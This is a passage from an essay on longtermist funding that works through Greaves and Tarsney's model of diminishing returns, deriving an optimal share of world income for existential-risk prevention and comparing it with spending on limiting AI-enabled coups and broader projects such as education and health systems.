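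How much to spend on prevention depends on how valuable it is now and how quickly that value falls. Greaves and Tarsney illustrate this by assuming that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, or 0.001% of its income, and that each further dollar is worth *k* times as much as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty. They also assume that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, both for prevention and for people's own consumption. The value of an extra dollar then halves whenever spending doubles, and their example implies that the best share of world income to spend on prevention is

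$$\text{share} = \frac{k}{k+4000}$$

The best share is about 0.25% if *k* is 10, 2.4% if *k* is 100, 20% if *k* is 1,000 and 71% if *k* is 10,000. A share of 71% would leave each person about $3,600 a year to live on. Some longtermists think *k* is 10 or less and others think it is 10,000 or more, so people who agree that prevention deserves more money may disagree completely about when to stop. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best longtermist work.

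The same pattern affects the choice between prevention and steering. Suppose an extra dollar spent on prevention is now worth 50 times as much as one spent on limiting AI-enabled coups. If returns to prevention fall as Greaves and Tarsney assume, and spending on limiting coups stays the same, an extra dollar will be equally valuable in either area once prevention spending has risen from $1 billion to $50 billion a year. A donor should then start to fund both. If the ratio starts at only 2, the donor should do so once prevention spending reaches $2 billion a year.

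Besides steering, the extra money could fund broader ways to reduce risk. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that once specialised projects such as asteroid defence, AI safety and counterterrorism have enough money, the best remaining options may be better education, competent government, working health systems and fewer wars. They find this somewhat more plausible than a bleak world in which most people work on the specialised projects and the rest grow just enough rice and beans to feed them. The broader projects have obvious benefits for people alive today, and governments already spend heavily on most of them, so a longtermist donor would have to look for the neglected parts, such as disease surveillance in poor countries.
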